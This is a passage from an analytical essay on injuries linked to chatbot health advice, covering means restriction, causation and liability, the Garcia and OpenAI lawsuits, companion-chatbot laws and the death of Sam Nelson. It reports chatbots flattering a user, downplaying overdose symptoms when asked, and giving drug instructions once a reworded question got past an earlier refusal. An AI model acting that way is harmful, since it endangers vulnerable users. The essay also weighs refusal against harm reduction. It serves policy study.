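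According to *Rulemaking History for OTC Daytime Sedative Drug Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave notice of a rule on over-the-counter sedatives on 8 December 1975 and issued the final version on 22 June 1979. The FDA could act against any product that broke the rule and entered interstate trade after 24 December 1979. A separate rule on sleep aids followed on 14 February 1989, according to the FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Nighttime Sleep-Aid Drug Products*. These dates probably explain why the case report places the end of medicinal bromide "between 1975 and 1989". Some manufacturers removed bromide sooner, including the maker of Bromo-Seltzer, a popular headache remedy, in 1975.

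Bromism has been far less common since then. Regulators ended the trade, but they probably deserve less credit than Psychiatric Times gives them, because the RAND chapter describes sales falling for years before the products disappeared.

The wording of the rule helps explain how a man could still poison himself in the 2020s. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Drug products marketed as over-the-counter (OTC) daytime sedatives* (2013) states that no ingredient is generally recognised as safe and effective for this use, so any product that a company labels or promotes as a daytime sedative needs approval as a new drug. The rule therefore depends on what the seller claims for a product, and a company that sells sodium bromide as an industrial chemical makes no such claim.

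For decades this was enough, partly because hardly anyone would have thought of eating an industrial chemical. The patient apparently got the idea from ChatGPT and bought the chemical online. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the internet has made substances containing bromide easier to get. A restriction that covers only the usual reason for buying a substance may therefore be weaker now that anyone can ask a chatbot for unusual reasons.

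### Smaller packs of a painkiller

Researchers have studied means restriction most thoroughly in suicide prevention. Many suicidal crises are brief, and people can survive them if nothing very dangerous is within reach. (Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain, at any hour.)

In September 1998 the British government limited how much of a common painkiller a shop could sell in one pack. Interviews with overdose survivors had shown that many acted on impulse and used medicine they already had at home, and smaller packs would leave less of the painkiller in the home.

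Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, measured the result with an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the years before a change and asks whether the later figures depart from it. In its simplest form,

deaths = a + b × time + c × law + d × time since the law,

where "law" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. A sudden drop gives a negative c, and a change in the trend shows up in d.

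Coroners in England and Wales recorded an average of 17 fewer suicides and deaths of undetermined intent from the painkiller each quarter than the earlier trend predicted. Over eleven and a quarter years that came to 765 fewer deaths, a fall of 43 per cent. The fall was 36 per cent on the more cautious assumption that deaths would have stayed level without the law.

Overdoses did not become rarer, at least in Oxford, where one hospital saw 567 non-fatal cases per year before the law and 602 per year after it. The law seems to have worked in the event row of the matrix, by making overdoses less dangerous.

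Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, doubt that the law caused the drop. They found a similar drop up to 2004, but deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell in much the same way, so the smaller packs may have had no effect if all drug deaths were falling.

Aspirin is a poor comparison because the same law limited its packs. Antidepressants are a better one, since they need a prescription and the law did not apply to them. Gunnell and colleagues had five more years of data, and their estimate hardly changed when they allowed for the decline in other drug deaths. But the sudden drop disappeared when they dated the change to January 1998, when manufacturers began altering their packs. They also couldn't measure how many people turned to other methods, although overall suicides were falling.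 The law probably saved lives, but perhaps fewer than 765.

Wider reviews are also mixed. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes one review in which five of six studies found that hospital admissions fell by 11 to 31 per cent after the law. That review found conflicting evidence on deaths and concluded that the limits might not be enough on their own. Later studies were more favourable.

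### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s, and most of these deaths were from pesticide poisoning. Many small farmers kept pesticides at home. The government banned several of the most toxic products between 1984 and the late 1990s, and the suicide rate fell from about 47 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 24 in 2005, according to *Prospective policy analysis*.

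In 2008 it announced a phased ban on three more. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to compare the deaths that followed with the trend from 2001 to 2010. The last column gives the difference in 2015, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

| Suicide deaths | Rate per 100,000 in 2011 | Rate per 100,000 in 2015 | Deaths in 2015 compared with the earlier trend |
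|---|---|---|---|
| From pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 | 937 fewer (574 to 1,389) |
| From all other causes | 9.9 | 10.1 | 394 more (188 to 578) |
| Total | 18.3 | 14.3 | 495 fewer (191 to 828) |

The table also shows the best available measure of substitution. Knipe and colleagues call the rise in other methods modest, and in the raw rates it was only 2 per cent, but it looks larger against the earlier trend. There were 937 fewer pesticide deaths than expected but only 495 fewer deaths in total, so other methods seem to have replaced nearly half of those prevented. (In the text, they give 645 additional deaths from other methods instead of 394, which would make the share about two-thirds.) On either figure, hundreds fewer people died in 2015 than expected from the earlier trend.

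Pesticide deaths were 10 per cent below the trend in 2011 and 51 per cent below it in 2015. A gradual fall is consistent with farmers using up old stock, but it could also have other explanations, such as falling unemployment or better medical care. Knipe and colleagues consider both and find neither sufficient. Rice yields rose over the same period, so the bans don't seem to have harmed the country's main crop.

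Substitution is usually partial, which matters for AI advice. When one means was restricted, some people found another, but many evidently did not, although critics of means restriction often assume that a determined person will.

### Safer gas and safer bottles

Britain's switch to less toxic domestic gas is the classic case because the industry made it for commercial reasons, not to prevent suicide. Until the 1960s, the gas in British homes came mostly from coal and contained carbon monoxide. In 1988 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most of Europe. Deaths from domestic gas almost disappeared, and suicides by other methods did not make up the difference.

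The replacement was passive protection in Haddon's sense, because households had nothing to learn or remember. It also changed the hazard's basic qualities, as a breakaway pole does, and the new product did the same job as the old one. Very few dangerous products have such a convenient replacement.

Child-resistant packaging protects children too young to judge danger. A 1970 US law led to child-resistant caps on many medicines and household chemicals. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the law, estimated in 1996 that young children's deaths from swallowing prescription medicines were up to 45 per cent lower than they would have been without the caps. In 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi had argued that some parents became less careful because they trusted the caps. Both could be right, since the caps can save more children than the carelessness harms.

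Child-resistant packaging can prevent some of the injuries that parents ask chatbots about, such as the one in the question about a swallowed penny that might have been a button battery. A US law of 2022 requires child-resistant battery compartments on many household products. A child who can't open the compartment can't swallow the battery, so a chatbot's wrong assumption about it can't lead to harm. A child-resistant cap would not have stopped the bromide patient, because an adult can open it.

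### A person or a check at the point of sale

A person who asks questions can also be a barrier to injury. For example, a pharmacist can ask at the counter what a product is for, as a careful chatbot would in the conversation.

Australia's experience is a reason not to expect too much from this. In June 2020 it began requiring a pharmacist to be involved in each sale of one form of the same painkiller. InSight+ (2025) reports on a study that found no reduction in poisonings with that form and an increase in poisonings with other drugs. The rule added a pharmacist to the sale but, unlike the British law, did not make what the customer took home any less dangerous.

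The bromide patient might have responded better than people who intend to harm themselves, who have a reason to hide it from a pharmacist. He thought he was improving his diet, and if someone had asked him what the chemical was for, he would probably have said that it was to replace salt.

He bought it online, where no such conversation had to take place. An online seller could ask about the intended use, put a warning beside the order button, or sell certain chemicals only to businesses. These checks are feasible, since European Union law already requires sellers to check the buyers of some chemicals that people could use to make explosives. A buyer can lie about the intended use, but someone who has made an honest mistake has no reason to. It is unknown whether these checks would prevent accidental poisonings.

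All these measures burden people who use the product safely. Before Australia introduced smaller packs of paracetamol on 1 February 2025, people consulted about the change worried about its effect on patients with chronic pain, especially those living far from a pharmacy, and its cost to people with low incomes. Connections' *Paracetamol pack sizes and availability are changing* estimates less than one poisoning death per million packs sold. If the limits prevented 43 per cent of those deaths, the highest British estimate, they would inconvenience the buyers of more than two million packs for each life saved.

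Limiting pack sizes may still be worthwhile, since a death is far worse than a small inconvenience. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, also softened the limits and says pharmacists can still supervise sales of larger packs.

Accidental overdoses are closer to AI-mediated injury than intentional ones are, because the person was trying to treat pain. In New South Wales, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* found that intentional poisonings were more common but accidental ones more often led to liver injury and death. It suggests that the new limits may reduce large accidental overdoses, and also recommends teaching people about safe use, which chatbots could support or undermine.

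### Doctors people can afford, and people nearby

The environment also affects whether someone asks a chatbot at all. Some people in KFF's first poll had turned to AI largely because of the cost of seeing a professional. Affordable care might therefore prevent some injuries by giving people someone better to ask. It would also help after a bad answer, since people who can see a doctor cheaply are more likely to check the advice with one.

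Cost only partly explains why people ask chatbots about health. Four in five of those who had done so did not call cost a major reason. In Britain seeing a family doctor is free, yet the team at Birmingham still saw a need for a chatbot users' guide. Convenience, waiting times and embarrassment probably matter too, and cheaper appointments don't address them. No study seems to have tested whether better access to care reduces reliance on chatbots or the injuries that follow from their advice.

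Injury researchers find social causes when they look for them. Sadeghi-Bazargani, Azami-Aghdash and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring possible causes of fatal burns in 2007 using Haddon’s Matrix*, interviewed people who knew about 11 burn cases in one Iranian province. They sorted 202 contributing factors into the matrix, and 110 fell under the physical and social environment, including distance from hospital, the cost of treatment and the lack of a burn ward. That total is high largely because the environment had two of the four columns, which averaged 55 factors each, compared with 54 in the column for the person.

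Such social causes are harder to act on than to list, and programmes that start from them can easily end up asking individuals to be more careful. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* compared 9,853 injured children in Manitoba with 49,442 others. The odds of injury were 43 per cent higher for children in protective care and 13 per cent higher for those whose families received income assistance. The researchers proposed 12 programmes, such as home visits, swimming lessons and subsidised smoke detectors. All 12 were wholly or partly active protection, and most consisted of teaching. The researchers also recommended broader changes, such as financial support for poor families.

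Relatives and friends may also notice signs of a slow exposure. By the time the bromide patient reached hospital, he was distilling his own water and eating a vegetarian diet so strict that he lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. Anyone who often ate with him would have had reason to ask about his diet. But some of the people who confide most in chatbots are isolated.

### When there is nothing to restrict

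Means restriction would have helped little in three of the four cases compared earlier, because the cases of Wan, Winters and the New Jersey man involved no dangerous purchase. Some chatbots also advised giving water to infants, and no one could restrict access to water.

Other parts of the environment could have mattered in these cases, such as a neurologist Wan trusted or better lighting where the New Jersey man fell. But these are separate measures that depend on many different people, whereas one company can change a model for all its users.

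Chatbots may also make substitution easier. Psychiatrists were already worried about substitution in 1952, when *Bromide Intoxication* warned that new restrictions on barbiturates, another sedative, might bring bromism back. At the time, someone who wanted a replacement had to know of one or ask a druggist. Now a user can tell a chatbot that a product is unavailable and immediately get a list of alternatives. The bromide case began with a search for a substitute. So the partial substitution in Sri Lanka may be a poor guide to what would happen among people who ask a chatbot whenever they meet an obstacle.

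The people in these studies also differ from most users who follow bad advice. Smaller packs and pesticide bans work partly because a crisis passes while the danger is out of reach. The bromide patient was carrying out a plan, and a week's delay would probably not have changed his mind, so a limit on quantity might have done little for him. But he wanted to be healthy, and a plain warning from the seller that the chemical is poisonous to eat might have been enough to stop him.

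## Does the user's decision shift responsibility away from the developer?

In every case described so far, a person read some text and then decided what to do. Critics attribute the injury to the text, and developers answer that the decision was the person's own. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what caused an injury with who is to blame for it and where prevention would work best.

### Cause, blame and prevention

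The usual legal test of causation is whether the injury would have happened without the thing in question. By this test, an injury has many causes. The bromide poisoning required the man's decision to give up chloride, the text he read, and a seller willing to send him the chemical. Blame depends on what each party knew and ought to have done, and the seller may have done nothing wrong. The best preventive change is the one that would avert the most harm at a reasonable cost, even if a blameless seller has to make it.

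OpenAI told Scott Winters that a chatbot is only part of the story behind someone's medical decisions. That is true of the causes, but it doesn't settle who is at fault or how to prevent injuries. Critics make the opposite mistake when they argue that a company must be to blame because it could have prevented an injury cheaply, since the company may have had no way of knowing about the danger.

### The argument from a free and informed act

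The classic source for the developers' argument is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. If a breeze spreads the fire, he has burned down the forest. If a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger has. Applied to a chatbot, the argument runs as follows:

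1. The user acted freely, without force or serious pressure.
2. The user understood the act and its likely results.
3. A free and informed act starts a new chain of events and is not a mere effect of what came before.
4. The injury therefore resulted from the user's act, not from the advice.
5. Nobody is responsible for the results of another person's free act, so the developer is not responsible.

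In most AI-mediated injuries, the user did not understand what they were doing, because the advice was wrong or left out the danger. The bromide patient chose to eat a salt substitute without knowing it was poisonous.

Hart and Honoré's book gives developers less support than its reputation suggests. In their account, a later act breaks the causal chain when the person means to cause the harm or to exploit the situation. The stranger with the petrol wanted the forest to burn, whereas the bromide patient was trying to become healthier. Hart and Honoré also treated giving someone a reason to act, for example by deceiving them, as a separate kind of causal link that can carry responsibility.

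The conclusion about responsibility is also too strong. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open is partly responsible for a burglary, even though the burglar acted freely.

The argument is strongest when the chatbot gives an accurate warning and the user goes ahead. A walker who reads that a path is covered in snow, understands the danger and sets off anyway has accepted the risk of a fall without intending one, so few people would blame the adviser.

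### Haddon's reply

In his 1970 essay on the escape of tigers, Haddon argued that there is no logical reason to rank countermeasures in the same order as causes. His example was teacups sent by post. Careless handling may break them, but the sender can protect them by packing them well.

This doesn't refute Hart and Honoré, since it answers a different question. Someone can hold the user fully responsible and still want the chatbot changed. But safety measures cost money, and under the law, who pays depends mostly on who is at fault. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, proposed linking payment to prevention by putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A developer would then often pay even when the user had been careless, because one change to the model reaches millions of people. Many would find that unfair, and it might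 make some users less careful.

### An adult, a child and a person whose judgment is impaired

For a competent adult such as the bromide patient, the argument that a free choice shifts responsibility away from the developer fails only because he lacked information. If ChatGPT had told him plainly that bromide was poisonous to eat, most of the responsibility would have been his. Haddon's point would still have held, because a seller's refusal to supply the chemical would have protected him even then.

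The argument that the user's decision shifts responsibility fails much earlier when the user is a child. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand that the character he loved was not real. By her account, his parents noticed that he had become withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who blamed social media because nobody had mentioned the app. They later took away his phone. If her account is right, the people trying to help him were acting on the wrong cause, and only the company could see the conversations.

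Impaired judgment is the hardest of the three because it varies and other people may not see it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that ChatGPT drew him further into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He was legally an adult, but an act that follows from a delusion is neither free nor informed in Hart and Honoré's sense. The bromide patient's judgment became impaired as the poison affected his mind, so the argument that his decisions shifted responsibility away from the developer weakened during a single exposure.

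Even if a developer can't diagnose its users, it can predict that some of them will be ill and design its product for them without identifying them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people out of 800 million.

### Design and expression in *Garcia*

Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At this stage a judge has to take the claimant's allegations as true, so she ruled on whether the law could cover the alleged conduct and made no finding about what happened.

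Garcia relied heavily on strict product liability, which requires an injured person to show that a defect in a product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product. American courts have also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, even when bereaved families blamed a video game or a fantasy role-playing book for a death. But Judge Conway also cited a case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that the design of the driver's app was distracting. A Florida court treated that app as a product because the complaint was about its design, not any message in it.

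Judge Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as pausing to type. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices.

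Her distinction is harder to apply to ordinary advice, where the complaint is usually about the answer itself. The closest precedent is probably *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it mentions bromide as a replacement for chloride, but it looks more like the chart when it draws up a personal schedule for stopping a medicine, as Bowen Wan's parents allege one did.

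A good lawyer can restate almost any bad answer as a design failure, for instance by arguing that the product should have asked what the chloride was for. This is useful in practice because the court then examines something the developer could change for every user, rather than a single sentence.

### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants mainly argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. They relied on users' right to receive speech, since a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

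She declined to decide the question, and some later accounts make too much of her ruling. A stronger version of the defendants' argument than the one she rejected is that readers have an interest in getting information whoever or whatever wrote it, and that a law letting courts punish every false sentence about health would threaten encyclopedias too. But that interest gives little protection to a missing age check, which provides the user with no information. Courts are still considering the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a First Amendment dispute in a lawsuit about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

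Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person generally can't sue a social network over another user's bad medical advice. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the company that runs it is probably the provider of those answers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not cover even TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos, because the selection was TikTok's own expression.

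A developer could reply that the user supplied the prompt and other people wrote the training data. This reply is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes a diet plan. A developer that also uses a free-speech defence, calling the answers its own expression, can't easily say that somebody else provided them.

### Misuse, terms of use and foreseeable risk

OpenAI has cited a user's conduct in its legal defense. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued the company. In its court response that November, OpenAI blamed his death at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm.

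General Motors once made a similar argument, that it had no duty to make cars safe in collisions because cars were not meant for collisions. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1966, but another rejected it two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors*. Larsen had been hurt when a head-on crash drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into his head. The court held that crashes were a foreseeable part of using a car, so the maker had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused. Haddon held the same view, and most American courts came to accept it.

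By the same reasoning, a rule against a use of a chatbot doesn't make that use unforeseeable. OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, yet the company publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health. Terms protect a developer even less when the user is a child, because the law generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

Foreseeability also mattered in *Garcia*, where the defendants denied having any duty to Sewell. Judge Conway found no authority for treating control over an app like a hospital's custody of a patient. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it has a duty to reduce it or see that others take precautions. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test. The law therefore considers control when assigning blame, as Haddon did when choosing countermeasures.

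The defence is stronger where the danger was hard to see. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in the Florida State case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A deliberate attack on other people also resembles Hart and Honoré's stranger with the petrol much more than a mistaken diet does.

The user's decision can reduce the developer's responsibility without removing it, because a court can find both at fault. California, where most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are, divides damages by share of fault. If a jury there put a loss at $1 million and found the user 40 per cent responsible, the developer would pay $600,000.

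### Where the cases stand

The *Garcia* case has not reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The families avoided years of litigation, but the distinction between design and expression still rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

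The main test is now in San Francisco, where the Superior Court of California is handling many lawsuits together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were 12 at first, and the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. The families' original motion, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight of the cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so the court can't decide every case on the vulnerability of children.

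Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Seeborg refused to pause a separate federal wrongful death case for the state cases, partly because a failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about. Knowing that a chatbot may encourage self-harm is different from knowing that it may encourage harm to others. By the same logic, lawsuits over medical advice will probably need their own evidence of what OpenAI knew. The published report of the bromide case would be part of that evidence for any later injury.

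On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims are similar to those Meta settled in August.

A newer group of lawsuits accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The claimants are Winters (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*), Wan's parents (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

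This approach avoids the argument over products, but it could make chatbots less safe. Licensing laws generally apply when someone assesses a particular patient, not to books or general information. A chatbot that asks about age, symptoms and other medicines before answering looks more like a doctor than one that gives everybody the same reply, but it is also likely to be safer. If courts treat tailored advice as the offence, developers may remove the questions that protect people. Courts would do better to ask whether the advice met a reasonable standard, as they do with pharmacists.

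### What companion-chatbot laws require

Legislators have moved faster than the courts, mainly on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The table compares it with later and similar measures, drawing on *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) and *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026).

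| Measure | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Tell users they are talking to AI if they could be misled; have a published protocol for suicidal thoughts, with referral to crisis services; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; limit sexual content for minors |
| New York, companion law | Tell users regularly that the chatbot is not human; have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, with referral to crisis services |
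| Illinois, therapy law | No chatbots offered as therapists |
| Washington, act of March 2026 | No manipulative features that keep users engaged |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | No companion chatbots for minors |

The State News (2026) reports that the researchers Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius see too little evidence to support repeatedly reminding users that an AI companion is not human. A reminder would not have helped the bromide patient, who knew he was using software.

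The laws have a larger gap for injuries that follow from AI advice. They cover suicide, sex and emotional attachment, but none of the requirements in the table would require a chatbot to ask why someone wants to replace chloride.

### Bans as recalls

Bernstein, writing for the Brookings Institution, proposes treating bans on companion chatbots for minors as product recalls. A ban sounds permanent, but a recalled product can return once its maker has fixed it. The maker would have to show that the chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't foster dependence and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could order recalls, but Bernstein expects them to do so rarely. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know that an agency could order them.

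Recalls suit software well because a developer could disable a harmful feature over the internet, as carmakers already do with some repairs. This would be passive protection. A recall rule would also put the same demands on every competitor. Bernstein argues that no company can afford to make its chatbot less engaging on its own, although the Insurance Institute's crash tests suggest that buyers will sometimes reward safety if they can see it.

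ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) objects that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour. It cites a survey in which 72 per cent of them had tried an AI companion, but this doesn't show that they benefited. Bernstein cites a study in which 3 per cent of users said the companion app Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, as well as research linking heavy use to greater loneliness. A recall would remove both effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

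Companies could also move abroad. Bernstein wants Apple and Google to remove banned apps from their American stores. That would stop most casual users, but not those who use a website or download a model.

It is harder to say which products the recall would cover. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating companion chatbots from others makes little sense for policy, because people use general chatbots for companionship too. Wan, for example, considered ChatGPT a friend. Bernstein includes general products that simulate companionship and exempts others, such as a trip-planning bot, but many products simulate companionship and also help with tasks like planning trips.

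There is also no accepted test for whether a chatbot displaces human relationships. A carmaker can show that a new brake works, but a developer might never be able to prove that its chatbot doesn't displace relationships, and the recall would then be a ban. A narrower recall power might work better for physical injuries. If a model gave dangerous answers about medicines in a fixed set of test conversations, an agency could order a repair and run the tests again.

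### Chatbots as health products

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues for regulating AI companions like medicines and medical devices, whose makers have to prove them safe before selling them. Regulators currently decide whether software is a medical device based on its maker's intended use. Bernstein would have them decide based on its effect on health.

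Judging products by their effects would close a gap left by rules based on sellers' claims. The history of bromide shows this gap, because one such rule did not cover the industrial chemical. Similarly, a notice that a chatbot is not for diagnosis helps keep it outside the rules for medical devices, however people use it.

The proposal could also lead to regulating almost everything, since recipe sites and running apps affect health too. Approval is also slow. Brookings puts the path to market at about nine years for a drug and seven for a device, while GPT-4o was available for less than two years. Requiring approval before sale would therefore either stop most new models or apply to versions that nobody uses any more. Testing each release for known dangers, with a power to order repairs, would keep the useful part of the proposal.

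### Whether liability changes design

Some design changes came soon after lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. The safeguards in the Northeastern University tests were also strongest on suicide and self-harm, the subject of most of the early lawsuits. This is what one would expect if liability led developers to add safeguards, but only against harms that reach court. The press and legislators were focusing on the same harms, so the lawsuits may explain only part of the change.

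The size of the incentive depends on how many injured people sue. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent five injuries, each with losses of $1 million. It is clearly worth having. But if one injured person in ten wins a case, and courts put 60 per cent of the fault on the company, the company saves only

5 × $1 million × 0.1 × 0.6 = $300,000

a year by adding it. Bad publicity adds to the incentive, but on legal costs alone the company would do without the safeguard. Most people hurt by a chatbot's advice may never connect the two, as the bromide patient at first did not, so one in ten may even be optimistic.

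Different legal claims also give companies different incentives. Under the Florida rule that Judge Conway cited, a claim for failure to warn fails if the injured person didn't read the warning. A company can therefore benefit legally from a notice that protects nobody, though such a notice is a weaker defence against a claim that the design was defective. Disclaimers had almost vanished from medical answers by 2025, so the fear that liability would fill every answer with them hasn't come true so far. They remain in the terms of service because lawyers need them there, although few users read those terms.

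The effect on logging is more mixed. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep conversations, which reduces users' privacy, and in the Raine case OpenAI used the logs to argue that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Raine to sources of help. Logs can also help injured users, but the doctors in the bromide case had none.

Companies may, however, become reluctant to study what the logs contain. In *Garcia*, warnings by Google's own researchers helped persuade the judge that Google might have known the product was defective. The legal scholar Eric Goldman objects in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that at this stage the court couldn't consider what Google had done to correct the problem. A developer could conclude that it is safer not to look for injuries. Courts could reduce that risk by giving companies credit for fixing the dangers they find and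 treating it as a serious fault to ignore them.

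## Does refusing to answer prevent injuries or send people elsewhere?

A developer that fears lawsuits can have its chatbot refuse to discuss dangerous subjects. Refusal looks like passive protection because nobody can follow advice the chatbot never gives, but someone who gets no answer may ask a worse source or go ahead without asking anyone. Supporters of harm reduction, the approach behind the Birmingham users' guide, accept that some people will take the risk anyway, and want chatbots to give them better answers instead of none. Supporters of refusal and supporters of harm reduction both want the model changed, and both can point to the death of Sam Nelson.

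### The death of Sam Nelson

SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) draws on chat logs that Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the newspaper. In November 2023, when he was 18, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold supplement would have a strong effect. He said there was little information online and he didn't want to take too much by accident. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health care professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he replied, and closed the tab.

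He kept using ChatGPT over the next 18 months, asking about homework and computer problems as well as drugs. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), a summary of the lawsuit, reports that his messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before he died. ChatGPT was still refusing his drug questions in April 2024. His parents allege that this changed with the release of GPT-4o that May, because OpenAI's new guidelines called for the model to inform people about such topics without trying to change their minds.

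The later answers became more specific. In February 2025 ChatGPT warned Nelson against a plan, then told him how to carry it out after he reworded the question to sound milder. On another occasion, when he was thinking of taking more of a medicine next time, ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend typed into his ChatGPT account that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency, but its answers became more relaxed over the next ten hours. Nelson asked it to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry, and it told him that a symptom was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that the symptom might have meant Nelson's nervous system was starting to shut down.

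Nelson survived that time. Shortly after midnight on 31 May 2025, he asked for advice again. ChatGPT warned him that what he was considering was dangerous, then gave him specific instructions for doing it and offered more help if he felt no better. His mother found him dead that afternoon, the day after she had taken him to a clinic for help. He was 19 and had died of an accidental overdose that probably stopped his breathing.

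Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT gave Nelson a final warning and whether he followed its advice. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that he followed it and that ChatGPT did not give even a basic warning that it could be fatal. His mother told the US Congress that ChatGPT had assured him it was safe, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper. But the logs that SFGATE reviewed contain both a warning and a condition that Nelson had not met, so SFGATE concluded that he did not follow the advice. Even the complaint, as PPC Land summarises it, quotes an earlier message from the same conversation that describes such mixing as "how people stop breathing".

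The logs are better evidence than the lawyers' summary, but they don't show that the chatbot's advice was sound. Smolin said he would never have recommended any amount in Nelson's situation, so the advice would have been bad even if Nelson had met the condition.

OpenAI told reporters that the version Nelson used is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). That version had scored 32 per cent on "realistic" conversations and zero on "hard" ones in OpenAI's own health tests.

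### The case for refusing

Nelson's parents want a court to make OpenAI build in fixed refusals of questions about illicit drugs. One reason for such refusals is that a partial answer can falsely reassure people. Someone who reads a warning followed by instructions may assume that the instructions already account for the danger. Answering also implies that the plan is reasonable to discuss. In their complaint, the parents call ChatGPT a "validator of harmful behaviors", according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*.

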